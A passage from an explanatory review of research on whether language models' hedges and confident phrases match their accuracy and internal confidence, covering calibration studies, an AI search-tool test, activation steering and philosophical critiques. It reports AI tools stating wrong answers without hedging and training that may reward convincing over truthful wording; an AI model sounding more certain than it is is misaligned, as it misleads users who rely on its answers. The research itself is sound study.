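Answers with boosters were right 53% of the time and answers with hedges 32%, compared with 25% for random guessing. *Navigating the Grey Area* found the reverse pattern in GPT-3, but the researchers had chosen the markers, so the markers couldn't reflect the model's grasp of the question. A model that chooses its own markers can in principle use boosters only for easier questions.

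Confidently worded answers from these models were right only slightly more often. Boosters, such as "I'm certain", appeared in 20% of all answers and 17% of wrong ones. If those averages describe the same pool of answers, about 45% of all answers were correct, and boosters appeared in about 24% of the correct ones. Boosters were then about 1.4 times as common in correct answers as in wrong ones. Seeing one should have raised a reader's estimate that the answer was right from 45% to 53%, which is much less than "I'm certain" suggests.

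An average over nine models can also hide large differences between them. Ulmer and colleagues analysed five commercial models in 2025 and found that their use of boosters and hedges ranged from perfectly matching correctness to running opposite to it. A reader who learns to trust one model's "certainly" therefore can't assume that another model's deserves the same trust.

### The accuracy of a single phrase

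People disagree about what probability "fairly confident" represents, so it may be unfair to expect a model to use the phrase as any particular reader would. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a more forgiving test, which is whether a model's answers with a given phrase are right equally often across topics. If a model's "fairly confident" answers were right 60% of the time on every topic, users could learn to read the phrase as 60%, even if that seemed odd at first.

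Their measure is marker accuracy, which they call "marker confidence". For a marker W, a set of questions D and a model M,

marker accuracy(W, D, M) = (number of correct answers containing W) / (number of answers containing W).

The accuracy of answers given with a phrase is measured only against the answer key. The marker's internal confidence is a separate quantity that measures how strongly the model favours those answers.

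Here is an example with invented numbers, in which one model answers questions on two subjects:

| Marker | General knowledge | Law |
|---|---|---|
| "fairly confident" | 40 of 50 correct (80%) | 27 of 50 correct (54%) |
| "probably" | 30 of 50 correct (60%) | 31 of 50 correct (62%) |

Someone who had learned from the general-knowledge questions that "fairly confident" answers are right 80% of the time would overestimate their accuracy on the legal questions by 26 percentage points. The order of the phrases is also reversed on the legal questions, so this person would put more trust in the phrase that is less often right.

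Liu and colleagues ran the test on seven models and seven sets of questions, covering general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, medicine and law. They prompted each model to give its answer first and then add exactly one epistemic marker. They measured how often answers with each marker were right on one batch of questions, and used that rate to predict the accuracy of answers with the same marker on another batch, from either the same set or a different one.

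| Model | Average error, same set (points) | Average error, different set (points) | Agreement in marker ranking between sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.1 | 16.0 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 | 23.6 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.7 | 20.4 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.8 | 10.4 | 0.37 |
| Mistral-7B | 10.6 | 24.8 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o | 8.6 | 11.8 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.7 | 17.2 | 0.16 |
| Average | 8.2 | 17.7 | 0.21 |

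The last column is a rank correlation, which is 1 when the phrases keep the same order of reliability from one set to another and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The correlation is only 0.21, so knowing which of a model's phrases was most reliable on medical questions is little help in predicting which will be most reliable on legal ones.

The main reason seems to be that a phrase's accuracy depends on how hard the subject is. Answers containing a given phrase tended to be right more often on question sets where the model did better overall, with an average correlation of 0.76. The models kept using their phrases on harder subjects and were wrong more often when they did. A model that used "fairly confident" properly would use it less often on hard subjects, and the phrase would stay about equally accurate.

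The error of 8.2 points within a single set is weak evidence that the phrases were informative. If a model were right 70% of the time whatever phrase it used, the accuracy of each marker in one batch would predict its accuracy in a second batch from the same set almost perfectly, even though the phrases didn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Liu and colleagues did find some separation. Among markers a model used at least ten times on a set, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 20% of the mean. It fell to 12% among markers used at least 100 times, so part of the apparent difference between phrases was probably chance.

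Chance doesn't explain the unstable rankings, though. With only ten uses, a marker's measured accuracy has a margin of error of about 23 percentage points, which could easily change the rankings. But among markers with at least 100 uses, the average rank correlation was still only 0.21.

They also compared markers with numbers by asking the models to state their confidence from 0 to 100. The average error for numbers was 16.6 points, about twice the error for markers within one set. This comparison favours the markers, because the researchers had fitted the markers' values to answers from the same set but left the models' numbers unadjusted. When they applied the markers' values to a different set, six of the seven models had smaller errors with numbers.

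One of their criticisms seems too harsh. They count it as a failure to express uncertainty that only 4 of the 49 combinations of model and question set had markers with an accuracy below 10%. But all the questions were yes-or-no or multiple-choice, so random guesses would be right at least a fifth of the time. Answers with an accuracy below 10% would be worse than guesses, and a phrase like "I'm not sure" shouldn't have to mean that.

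A marker's accuracy tended to vary less between sets in models with higher overall accuracy (a correlation of −0.88 across the seven models). Seven models are too few to establish a trend, but the result is a reason not to assume that markers are equally unstable in newer and stronger models.

### Matching words to a known probability

A model can express the wrong level of confidence because it poorly estimates its chance of being right, or because it chooses words that don't match its estimate. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) isolates the second problem by giving models the probabilities and asking only for the words.

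Each prompt gave a forecast for an event, such as catastrophic floods next year, as a list of 100 probability estimates (0.08, 0.06, 0.12 and so on). The model had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how uncertain the forecast was, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". The likelihood phrase should depend on where the estimates centre, and the uncertainty phrase on how widely they spread.

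The researchers built 100 such forecasts and placed them in six settings: floods, cancer, severe drug allergy, gambling, restaurants and sightings of the northern lights. They tested nine models at ten temperatures (temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token) and repeated every prompt ten times.

Consistency is the share of pairs of repeats in which the model chose the same phrase. The calibration score measures whether stronger phrases go with higher numbers:

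calibration score = (correctly ordered pairs / all pairs) × log(phrases used) / log(phrases available).

A pair is two forecasts that the model described with different phrases, and it is correctly ordered if the stronger phrase went to the higher number. Ties count as half. For example, suppose a model is given probabilities of 5%, 35%, 65% and 95%, and calls the first two "unlikely" and the last two "likely". All four pairs are in the right order, but the model has used only two of the seven phrases, so it scores log 2 / log 7, or 0.36. If it swaps the phrases for 35% and 65%, one pair is in the wrong order and the score falls to 0.27.

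| Model | Likelihood: calibration | Likelihood: consistency | Uncertainty: calibration | Uncertainty: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.18 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.89 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.28 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.85 |
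| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |

DeepSeek R1 7B chose the same likelihood phrase in 96% of repeated pairs but had the worst calibration for likelihood. A model can be consistent and badly calibrated because consistency compares its answers to the same prompt, while calibration compares its answers to different prompts. If a model says "likely" every time it is given a 20% or an 80% forecast, it is perfectly consistent, but the phrase doesn't show which forecast it was given. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot a question three times and reads "very likely" each time knows that the wording is stable, but not whether it is right.

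No model improved when Cerda-Mardini and colleagues stated the centre and certainty of each forecast in the prompt, so arithmetic was not the models' main difficulty. Raising the temperature improved calibration slightly and reduced consistency. More randomness leads a model to use a wider range of phrases, which raises the calibration score.

GPT-5.4, the most capable model in the test, is an exception when expressing likelihood. Its phrases were on average within 8 percentage points of the values that published scales assign to them, including the scale of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Seven of the other models were off by 24 to 41 points. So at least one recent model can choose suitable words for a probability it is given. If such a model overstates its confidence in its own answers, it is more likely because it estimates its accuracy poorly or because training discouraged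 it from hedging.

The low scores for uncertainty are harder to interpret. Every model used only a few moderate phrases, such as "somewhat certain", which lowers the score sharply. A model that used only two phrases, even in perfect order, could not score above 0.36. The narrow range was partly reasonable, because even the widest forecasts in the test had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points by the standard formula for their distributions, so "completely uncertain" never fitted. When the researchers scored the models against the actual spread of each forecast, GPT-5.4 rose from 0.37 to 0.57, still far below its score for likelihood.

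### AI search tools in use

Laboratory prompts ask for a marker, but users of commercial products rarely do. In February 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight AI search tools without asking them to state their confidence. Columbia Journalism Review published the results in March as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers gave each tool excerpts from 200 news articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in its first three results.

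The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 had the highest, at 94%. Most of the tools rarely used phrases such as "it appears" or "it's possible".

ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, signalled a lack of confidence in 15 of its responses, and never declined to answer. The published account doesn't break down the 15 by correctness, but even if all of them were wrong, the other 185 answers included 119 wrong ones. At least 64% of the answers without a hedge were therefore wrong, which is troubling because readers tend to take a plain statement as a confident one.

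The paid products Perplexity Pro and Grok 3 answered more queries correctly than the free versions, but they also gave more wrong answers, mainly because they declined less often. Microsoft's Copilot, by contrast, declined more queries than it answered.

The test shows how these products behaved on one task in early 2025, and companies have since replaced many of the underlying models. The researchers ran each query once and warned that a second run would probably give different outputs. Tracing an excerpt to its source is also an unusual request, and a tool's failure at it may depend more on its search engine than on its language model. But when a search failed, the tool could easily and truthfully have said, "I couldn't find this article."

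### What short questions leave out

Almost all of this evidence comes from short questions with one right answer, which are easy to score. But a phrase such as "historians generally agree" normally appears in a long explanation, where nobody has asked the model to indicate how certain it is.

When a prompt demands exactly one marker per answer, the model has to include one even where it would normally have made a plain statement. The requested markers may therefore be more or less accurate than the few the model would have used without being asked.

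In longer answers, it can also be unclear which claims a marker covers. In a multiple-choice test, the marker clearly applies to the chosen option. But if a chatbot writes, "Historians generally agree that the blockade weakened the economy, which led to the government's collapse," a grader has to decide whether the phrase covers only the weakened economy or the collapse too. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that marker accuracy can't capture confidence in longer texts, where sentence structure also affects how certain a claim sounds.

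Testing consensus claims also requires an answer key that records expert opinion. If the key records only whether claims are true, a model could get high marker accuracy for "historians generally agree" by attaching it to true claims that historians dispute.

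## Do the phrases reflect the model's own confidence?

A model is faithfully calibrated if its wording matches its own confidence, whether or not its answer is right. Researchers test this by comparing how certain an answer sounds with how consistently the model gives it. So far the match is poor. In these tests, most models rarely hedged on factual questions unless the prompt told them to, and their hedges matched their confidence only loosely.

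### Estimating confidence by repeating the question

A model's token probabilities are an awkward guide to its confidence in a claim, because the model may spread them over several wordings of the same answer. Researchers therefore usually estimate confidence by repetition. They take one answer, ask the same question K more times, and have a second language model judge whether each new answer contradicts the claim in the first. Then

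confidence = 1 − (number of contradicting answers / K).

If five of 20 further answers contradict the claim, the confidence is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. Hedges make no difference at this stage. If the claim is that Obama was born in 1961, "I think he was born in 1961" counts as agreeing with it and "Probably 1955" counts as contradicting it.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) used this version in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* The judge model's scores had a correlation of 0.97 with scores based on the researchers' own labels for 100 examples. *MetaFaith* also counts each answer that neither supports nor contradicts the claim as half a contradiction. If 12 of the 20 answers support a claim, four contradict it and four don't mention it, the confidence is 1 − (4 + 2)/20 = 0.70. As a result, a detail that the model seldom mentions but would never get wrong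 has a confidence near 0.5.

Twenty answers give only a rough estimate. If a model would contradict a claim a quarter of the time in the long run, about a fifth of estimates from 20 answers would miss the true figure of 0.75 by more than ten points. The estimate also depends on the temperature. At the lowest setting, a model repeats nearly the same answer every time and so looks certain of everything. *MetaFaith* generated its further answers with beam search, which looks for the most probable answers instead of drawing them at random, so its figures may differ from how often a user would see each answer.

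The method can't detect a consistent error. A model that always names Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania gets a confidence of 1, so a perfectly faithful "certainly" can come with a false claim.

### Models that rarely hedge unless asked

Yona and her colleagues used the faithfulness score described earlier to compare this estimate with decisiveness in five models from 2023 and 2024: three sizes of Google's Gemini, plus GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The questions came from PopQA, which often asks about obscure people and works, and Natural Questions, a set of real user queries. The researchers removed ambiguous questions, which can have several right answers, so that varying answers would indicate the model's uncertainty.

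With an ordinary prompt, the models didn't hedge a single answer, even though their answers sometimes varied a lot. They scored between 0.52 and 0.57, where 0.5 is the score for always sounding certain.

The researchers then told the models to hedge when they were uncertain. Gemini Ultra improved to 0.70 on PopQA, the best result in the study. But when the researchers added four worked examples to the same instruction, Gemini Ultra fell back to 0.53, while GPT-4 rose from 0.58 to 0.63. Even in the best cases, decisiveness was only weakly linked to confidence. Models hedged claims that they repeated consistently, and stated claims plainly when their answers varied. None of these models reached 0.75, the score a model would get by attaching the same half-certain phrase to every answer regardless of its confidence.

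The scoring may have made the match look worse than it was. *MetaFaith* later tested Yona and her colleagues' method of scoring decisiveness on 300 reworded answers. The method's scores had a correlation of only 0.21 with human ratings, compared with 0.67 for a revised version. Noisy scores weaken any correlation, but they can't explain the first result, because a model that never hedges also fails to hedge when it is uncertain.

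*MetaFaith* repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with 16 models and ten sets of questions that included mathematics, science and common sense. When the models were not instructed to express uncertainty, their average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. They often used no hedges, and their average decisiveness stayed close to 1 even when their confidence was low.

A model that always sounds certain should score about 0.5, so some of the lowest scores need another explanation. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini both scored 0.00 on a set that asks whether an answer contains a hallucination (a fabricated or unsupported claim). Those zeros look more like a quirk of applying the measure to yes-or-no answers than evidence about wording. Without that set, GPT-4o-mini's average would be 0.50 instead of 0.45.

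Asking for uncertainty raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62. These averages use the prompt that worked best for each model on each set, which favors the models, yet none of the 160 combinations of model and set reached 0.75. Neither the wording of the instruction nor the size of the model made much consistent difference. Qwen2.5 averaged 0.61 with 7 billion parameters and 0.62 with 72 billion.

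The study also included models at different stages of training, so its results are relevant to whether post-training weakens the link between wording and confidence. The last column of the table below shows the rank correlation between a model's average decisiveness and its average confidence across the question sets.

| Model | Score, no instruction | Score, best instruction | Correlation of decisiveness with confidence |
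|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, assistant | 0.52 | 0.60 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, assistant | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Tulu 3 8B, trained on example answers | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after preference training | 0.40 | 0.53 | −0.08 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after final reinforcement learning | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.14 |

With the best instruction, the more heavily trained version of each model scores a little higher, which suggests that training helps a model follow a request to hedge. But of the 16 models, only the Llama base model and the first Tulu model had correlations that chance couldn't easily explain, and neither had been through preference training. One reading is that preference training made the models better at hedging on request but worse at hedging on the subjects where their answers varied. That would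 fit the evidence that reward models penalise hedges in general. The support for this reading is weak, though, because the correlations use averages over whole sets of questions and the Qwen base model doesn't show the pattern.

### Letting the model define its own phrases

These scores all assume that a phrase means what people take it to mean. The test of marker accuracy dropped that assumption, so a phrase could have a different meaning for each model, as long as the model used it consistently. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, published by Liu and Cohan in May 2026, gave models the same freedom in expressing their confidence.

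They gave 13 models questions from 11 sets and calculated each phrase's marker internal confidence, which is the model's average confidence in the sentences where the phrase appears. For a marker W, a set of questions D and a model M,

marker internal confidence(W, D, M) = (sum of M's confidence in sentences containing W) / (number of sentences containing W).

If "likely" appears in three sentences in which the model's confidence is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the internal confidence of "likely" is their average, 0.7. This measure parallels marker accuracy but uses the model's consistency instead of the answer key. Liu and Cohan counted only phrases that a model used at least ten times, and treated the absence of any marker as its own marker.

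Here are their figures for Qwen3-32B on five of the sets.

| Phrase | Obscure people and works (PopQA) | Hard factual questions (SimpleQA) | Spotting hallucinations (HaluEval) | Partly unanswerable questions (SelfAware) | Science exams (SciQ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "probably" | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| "likely" | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| "presumably" | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
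| "apparently" | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| "might" | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| "possibly" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The model's confidence depended more on the subject than on the phrase it used. It was more confident when it wrote "possibly" about science (0.86) than when it wrote "probably" about an obscure author or film (0.66). On the partly unanswerable questions, its confidence for all six phrases fell within four points, so a reader could learn almost nothing about its confidence from the phrase it chose.

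The table also shows how far a human reading of a phrase can be from the model's confidence. In a survey that Liu and Cohan used as a check, half of the respondents took "likely" to mean 70% or more. When Qwen3-32B used the word, its confidence was 96% on science questions and 57% on hard factual ones. A reader who assumed 70% would have underestimated the model's confidence on the science questions and overestimated it on the factual ones.

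Liu and Cohan measured this for all 13 models by calculating each phrase's internal confidence on one batch of questions and checking how far it was from the model's confidence in individual sentences from another batch. The table gives the average error when the second batch came from the same set as the first and when it came from a different one. Dispersion is the standard deviation of the phrases' internal confidence within a set, divided by the mean, so a low value means the phrases hardly differ. Rank agreement is the correlation between the order of the phrases in one set and in another.

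| Model | Error, same set | Error, different set | Dispersion | Rank agreement, with plain sentences | Rank agreement, without plain sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
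| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

The error averages about 12 points within a set and 20 points between sets. A phrase's internal confidence tended to be higher on sets where the model was more accurate, with a correlation above 0.6 for seven of the models. Between sets, the error halves from the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest, but GPT-5's error is larger than GPT-5 mini's, which is an exception to Liu and Cohan's claim that larger models within a family consistently had smaller errors.

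The paper's text and table also differ on dispersion. The text gives a range of 0.17 to 0.29, but the table has lower values for three models: GPT-5 at 0.16, and Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.08. The correction makes the finding stronger. If the average confidence were 0.9, a dispersion of 0.08 would put a typical phrase only about seven points from the average.

Perhaps these models are sure of most of their answers. Liu and Cohan reply that confidence generally ranged from 0 to 1 within each set, but a single doubtful answer is enough to produce that range. Their prompt may also be partly responsible, because it told the models to express their uncertainty by "precisely hedging" each answer and to "provide only your hedged answer". A model that is sure of nearly everything then has to hedge claims it would otherwise have stated plainly, so all of its hedges end up with high internal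 confidence. As with marker accuracy, the results describe only the phrases that models use on request.

Rank agreement is much better, at 0.68 or higher for most models, but a large part of it comes from plain sentences. This makes it weaker evidence that a model's phrases keep their order from one subject to another even though their values shift. Suppose the order is plain, "probably", "likely", "possibly" on one set and plain, "possibly", "likely", "probably" on another. The hedges are in exactly the opposite order, a correlation of −1, yet including the plain sentences raises the correlation to 0.2.

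When Liu and Cohan excluded unhedged sentences, agreement fell for 11 of the 13 models. The median fell from 0.77 to 0.39, with Gemini 2.5 Flash dropping from 0.86 to 0.39 and Qwen3-32B from 0.88 to 0.27. So whether one of these models hedged is usually a better indicator of its confidence than which hedge it used.

A model can even be more confident in its hedged sentences than in its plain ones. On the science questions, GPT-5's average confidence was 0.81 in sentences with "likely" and 0.74 in plain sentences. The half-a-contradiction rule may explain this, because it counts omissions as doubt. If GPT-5's plain sentences often included background details that its other answers left out, the rule would have lowered the measured confidence of those sentences.

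The automatic labelling also adds some noise. It counted "often" as an epistemic marker, although "colder oceans are often more hostile to algae" mainly describes frequency.

Some of the evidence is more positive. In the larger models, the phrases tended to cluster around a few distinct levels of confidence, while the smaller models had one dominant cluster. A reader might learn to recognize two or three levels of confidence from a larger model's phrases, but not the dozen or so that its vocabulary seems to distinguish.

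### Looking inside the model

Researchers can estimate a model's confidence from its answers by asking the same question repeatedly. They have also looked for signs of confidence in the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes as it processes text. Kadavath and colleagues did early work of this kind in 2022. In such work, researchers mostly tested whether these internal signs could predict correct answers, which leaves open whether the signs affect the model's wording.

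Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) took up the wording in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*. They used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and had a larger model score how uncertain each answer sounded. They picked out the questions that had led to the most uncertain wording and those that had led to the most certain wording. For each group they averaged the activations at the last token of the question, and then subtracted one average from the other:

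direction = average activation (uncertain wording) − average activation (certain wording).

Just before the answer began, the activations for the two groups were clearly separated in the middle and later layers, so the model's state already indicated how uncertain the answer would sound.

To find out whether this state affects the wording or merely accompanies it, the researchers changed it while the model was answering:

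new activation = old activation + α × direction.

The answers sounded more uncertain when α was positive and more certain when it was negative. This happened in all three models and on all three sets of questions, though the effect was weaker in Qwen2.5. A direction taken from one set of questions also worked on the other two. Changing this internal state along a single direction is therefore enough to change the wording.

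That direction isn't the same thing as confidence. Ji and colleagues measured confidence with semantic entropy, which starts from repeated answers, sorts them into groups with the same meaning, and computes

entropy = − sum of p × log p,

where p is the share of answers in each group. Twenty identical answers have an entropy of 0, and an even split between two answers has an entropy of 0.69. Before any intervention, the correlation between entropy and how uncertain the wording sounded averaged 0.28 for Mistral 7B, 0.32 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B. It was 0.60 for Llama 3.1 70B, which the researchers added for this part.

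Refusals probably lower some of these figures. A model that answers "I don't know" every time sounds as uncertain as possible, but its answers all agree, so its entropy is 0. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43% of the PopQA questions, and its correlation there was only 0.05. On TriviaQA, where it refused 5%, the correlation was 0.59.

The researchers then used the direction to bring the wording closer to the entropy. When a model's answers varied more than its wording suggested, they pushed the activations toward uncertainty in proportion to the gap. The average correlation for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.34 to 0.55, and the share of questions that got a confident wrong answer fell from 32.4% to 22.3%. About two-thirds of that fall came from the model giving fewer wrong answers because it refused more questions, and the rest came from wrong answers that now had a hedge. Correct answers also fell, from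 48.5% to 46.4%.

In a control experiment, the researchers pushed the activations in a random direction instead. Confident wrong answers still became less common, falling on TriviaQA from 23.3% to 20.1%, close to the 19.0% reached with the real direction. But the random push barely changed how uncertain the wrong answers sounded. On Natural Questions, their uncertainty score rose from 0.37 to 0.38 with the random direction and to 0.54 with the real one. Disturbing the model in almost any way seems to prevent some errors, but the effect on wording is specific to the direction.

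Ji and colleagues showed that a particular internal state can make a model sound more or less certain, but not that the model's confidence normally sets that state. The modest correlations suggest that other things affect it too. To test whether confidence sets the state, someone would have to change how sure a model is of an answer, perhaps by training it on the fact it needs, and see whether its hedges disappear. The direction may also have more to do with "I don't know" than with "probably", because uncertain wording was rare in the models' ordinary output except in refusals.

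The internal signal may contain information that repeated answers don't. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four places to look for uncertainty: the updates a model's components make to its activations, the activations themselves, the next-token probabilities, and the meanings of complete answers. Each is computed from the one before, so each step can lose information but not add any. Counting contradictions between answers uses only the last.

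A mathematics question put to a very small model, with half a billion parameters, illustrates the loss. The model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer, which indicated high confidence, but its activations lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty. On an opinion question, the token probabilities were spread over many phrasings, but the answers all took the same position.

The mathematics example is only an illustration, but if it is typical, measuring confidence by repeated answers makes some models look more certain than they are, and a hedge that seems unfaithful by that measure might match the model's activations. The example doesn't show that the activations affected any wording. In the Classical Chinese experiment, too, a model's probabilities separated real events from invented ones, while its expressions of doubt followed court etiquette.

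### Asking for a straight answer

A user can change a model's wording without directly altering its activations. *Demands Are All You Need* (2026), which a high-school student wrote and posted on the forum LessWrong, put 100 questions to three small commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). Half the questions were objective, such as who wrote *Hamlet*, and half were subjective, such as whether remote work is better than office work.

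Each model received each question in three forms. One invited caveats and nuances, one added nothing, and one demanded "a straight answer" with "no maybes, no qualifiers". GPT-4o-mini scored the resulting 900 responses for hedging, from 0 (none) to 4 (uncertainty dominates the response).

| Questions | Prompt invites caveats | Question alone | Prompt demands a straight answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | 2.38 | 1.59 | 0.43 |
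| Objective | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

On the subjective questions, hedging fell by more than 80% between the prompt that most invited caveats and the most demanding one. It had little room to fall on the objective questions, because the models hardly hedged on them unless the prompt invited it. When it did, they added a few caveats even to settled answers. Asked for the boiling point of water at sea level, one model gave 100°C and added that it can change with atmospheric pressure.

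The paper presents the experiment as a test of how urgently a prompt is phrased, but "no maybes, no qualifiers" is an instruction not to hedge, so the results mostly show that models follow such instructions. Comparing against the unmodified question is more informative than comparing the two extremes, because the inviting prompt was itself a request for hedges. The experiment included only one run of each combination, and a human rater who scored 100 of the responses matched GPT-4o-mini's score exactly on 67. Neither problem is likely to explain a fall from 1.59 to 0.43.

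The experiment didn't measure confidence, so it can't show that the models were equally confident under all three prompts. But a demand for directness gives a model no new information about remote work or programming languages. If its hedges mainly reflected its confidence, they shouldn't have disappeared so readily.

On a subjective question, a hedge may reflect disagreement among people rather than variation in the model's answers, and demanding a straight answer removed those hedges too. Asked for the best programming language for beginners, a model invited to add caveats wrote that the choice depends on the learner's goals and that Python is "widely recommended", which is a consensus claim. When the prompt demanded a straight answer, the model wrote that Python is the best language for beginners, without mentioning who recommends it.

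Only one of the 900 responses included criticism of the model's own compliance. Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether it is ethical to eat meat and told not to use qualifiers. It answered no, then added that it had left out the qualifiers at the user's request and that doing so was misleading.

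## Can a phrase learned by imitation still carry information?

Language models learn phrases such as "historians generally agree" by imitating human writers, and the models' expressions of doubt and certainty match their accuracy and confidence only loosely. Some philosophers conclude that a model's assurances are empty because it is trained to produce convincing text rather than true text. The opposing view is that a phrase informs readers if it appears more often with claims that warrant it, regardless of how the model learned it.

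### Speech without regard for truth

Harry Frankfurt distinguishes bullshitters from liars because bullshitters pay no attention to the truth, which a liar has to keep track of in order to hide. The philosopher Fisher (2024) gives the example of a politician who tells a town that its people make it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether they do.

In 2024 Hicks, Humphries and Slater applied this idea to ChatGPT. They argue that designers build language models to produce text a person might have written, whether or not it is true, and that a speaker who doesn't aim to tell the truth is indifferent to it. They call the result "soft bullshit", which requires no intention to mislead. They are less sure that models produce "hard bullshit", which requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. The argument for soft bullshit works even if models have no intentions,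 since they then don't intend to convey truths.

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) makes a similar argument about RLHF. It argues that annotators prefer polished answers to admissions of ignorance, and that this preference carries no information about whether an answer is true. How strongly a model asserts something would then depend on the impression it makes rather than on the evidence, which DeVilling calls "structural indifference". For example, a model with no access to tracking data might say that a package should arrive in three to five business days. The essay is conceptual and offers no new measurements.

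### Does indifference make a phrase uninformative?

A pattern can carry information even if nobody intended it to. Tree rings, for example, are wider in wet years. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a blog post about the 2024 argument, quotes Frankfurt's remark that bullshit "need not be false". Hicks and his co-authors also accept that a model can be right more often than chance, because true sentences are often the likely ones.

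Epistemic markers can track the truth in the same way. Suppose that writers use "historians generally agree" for about 60% of settled claims and 10% of disputed ones. A model that predicted their usage perfectly, claim by claim, would use the phrase at the same rates, giving it a likelihood ratio of 6 in favor of a claim being settled. The phrase would be informative because the writers' usage depended on expert opinion. We need experiments, rather than the definition of bullshit, to find out whether a real model predicts usage that well.

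DeVilling's premise about RLHF is also too strong. Truth affects the reward whenever annotators' choices depend on correctness, and an annotator who knows that Paris is the capital of France will mark down "Berlin". The premise is more plausible where annotators can't check the answer. Few of them can check what economic historians think about tariffs, so training may reward a consensus claim mainly for how it sounds. The Bullshit Index measures degrees of indifference to truth, which fits this mixed picture better than a single verdict on all of a model's output.

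One of DeVilling's examples confuses a model's uncertainty with disagreement among historians. A student asks what caused the Bronze Age collapse. The model assigns 40% probability to invasions by the "Sea Peoples", 30% to climate change, 20% to the collapse of economic systems and 10% to other theories, but its answer mentions only the Sea Peoples. DeVilling recommends that the model say historians still debate the cause. That may well be true, but the percentages don't support it, because they describe the model's confidence rather than historians' views.

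### Checking before answering

Fisher argues that language models can bullshit but don't have to. She starts with an objection to the 2024 argument: a program without intentions may not be a speaker at all. Wind in the trees can sound like "shhh" without telling anyone to be quiet, and it would be odd to call the wind indifferent to the truth. She therefore defines "mindless bullshitting" without mentioning attitudes. A model does it when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether its answer is true.

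By this definition, developers can stop a model from bullshitting by adding a check. The software might compare a draft with online sources and delete the doubtful parts or flag them, as a person would by adding "maybe". It might also pass a calculation to a separate math program, or retrieve a statement from a document instead of generating one.

Fisher illustrates the difference with a question about John Major, the former British prime minister. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT to describe the time he fell into a pond, though she had no reason to think he ever had. ChatGPT produced a detailed story set in the summer of 1992. When she repeated the question a month later, it replied that there was no "historical record or credible source" for such an incident. ChatGPT seemed to her to have begun checking its answers, though she notes that other users still got false stories from similar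 prompts.

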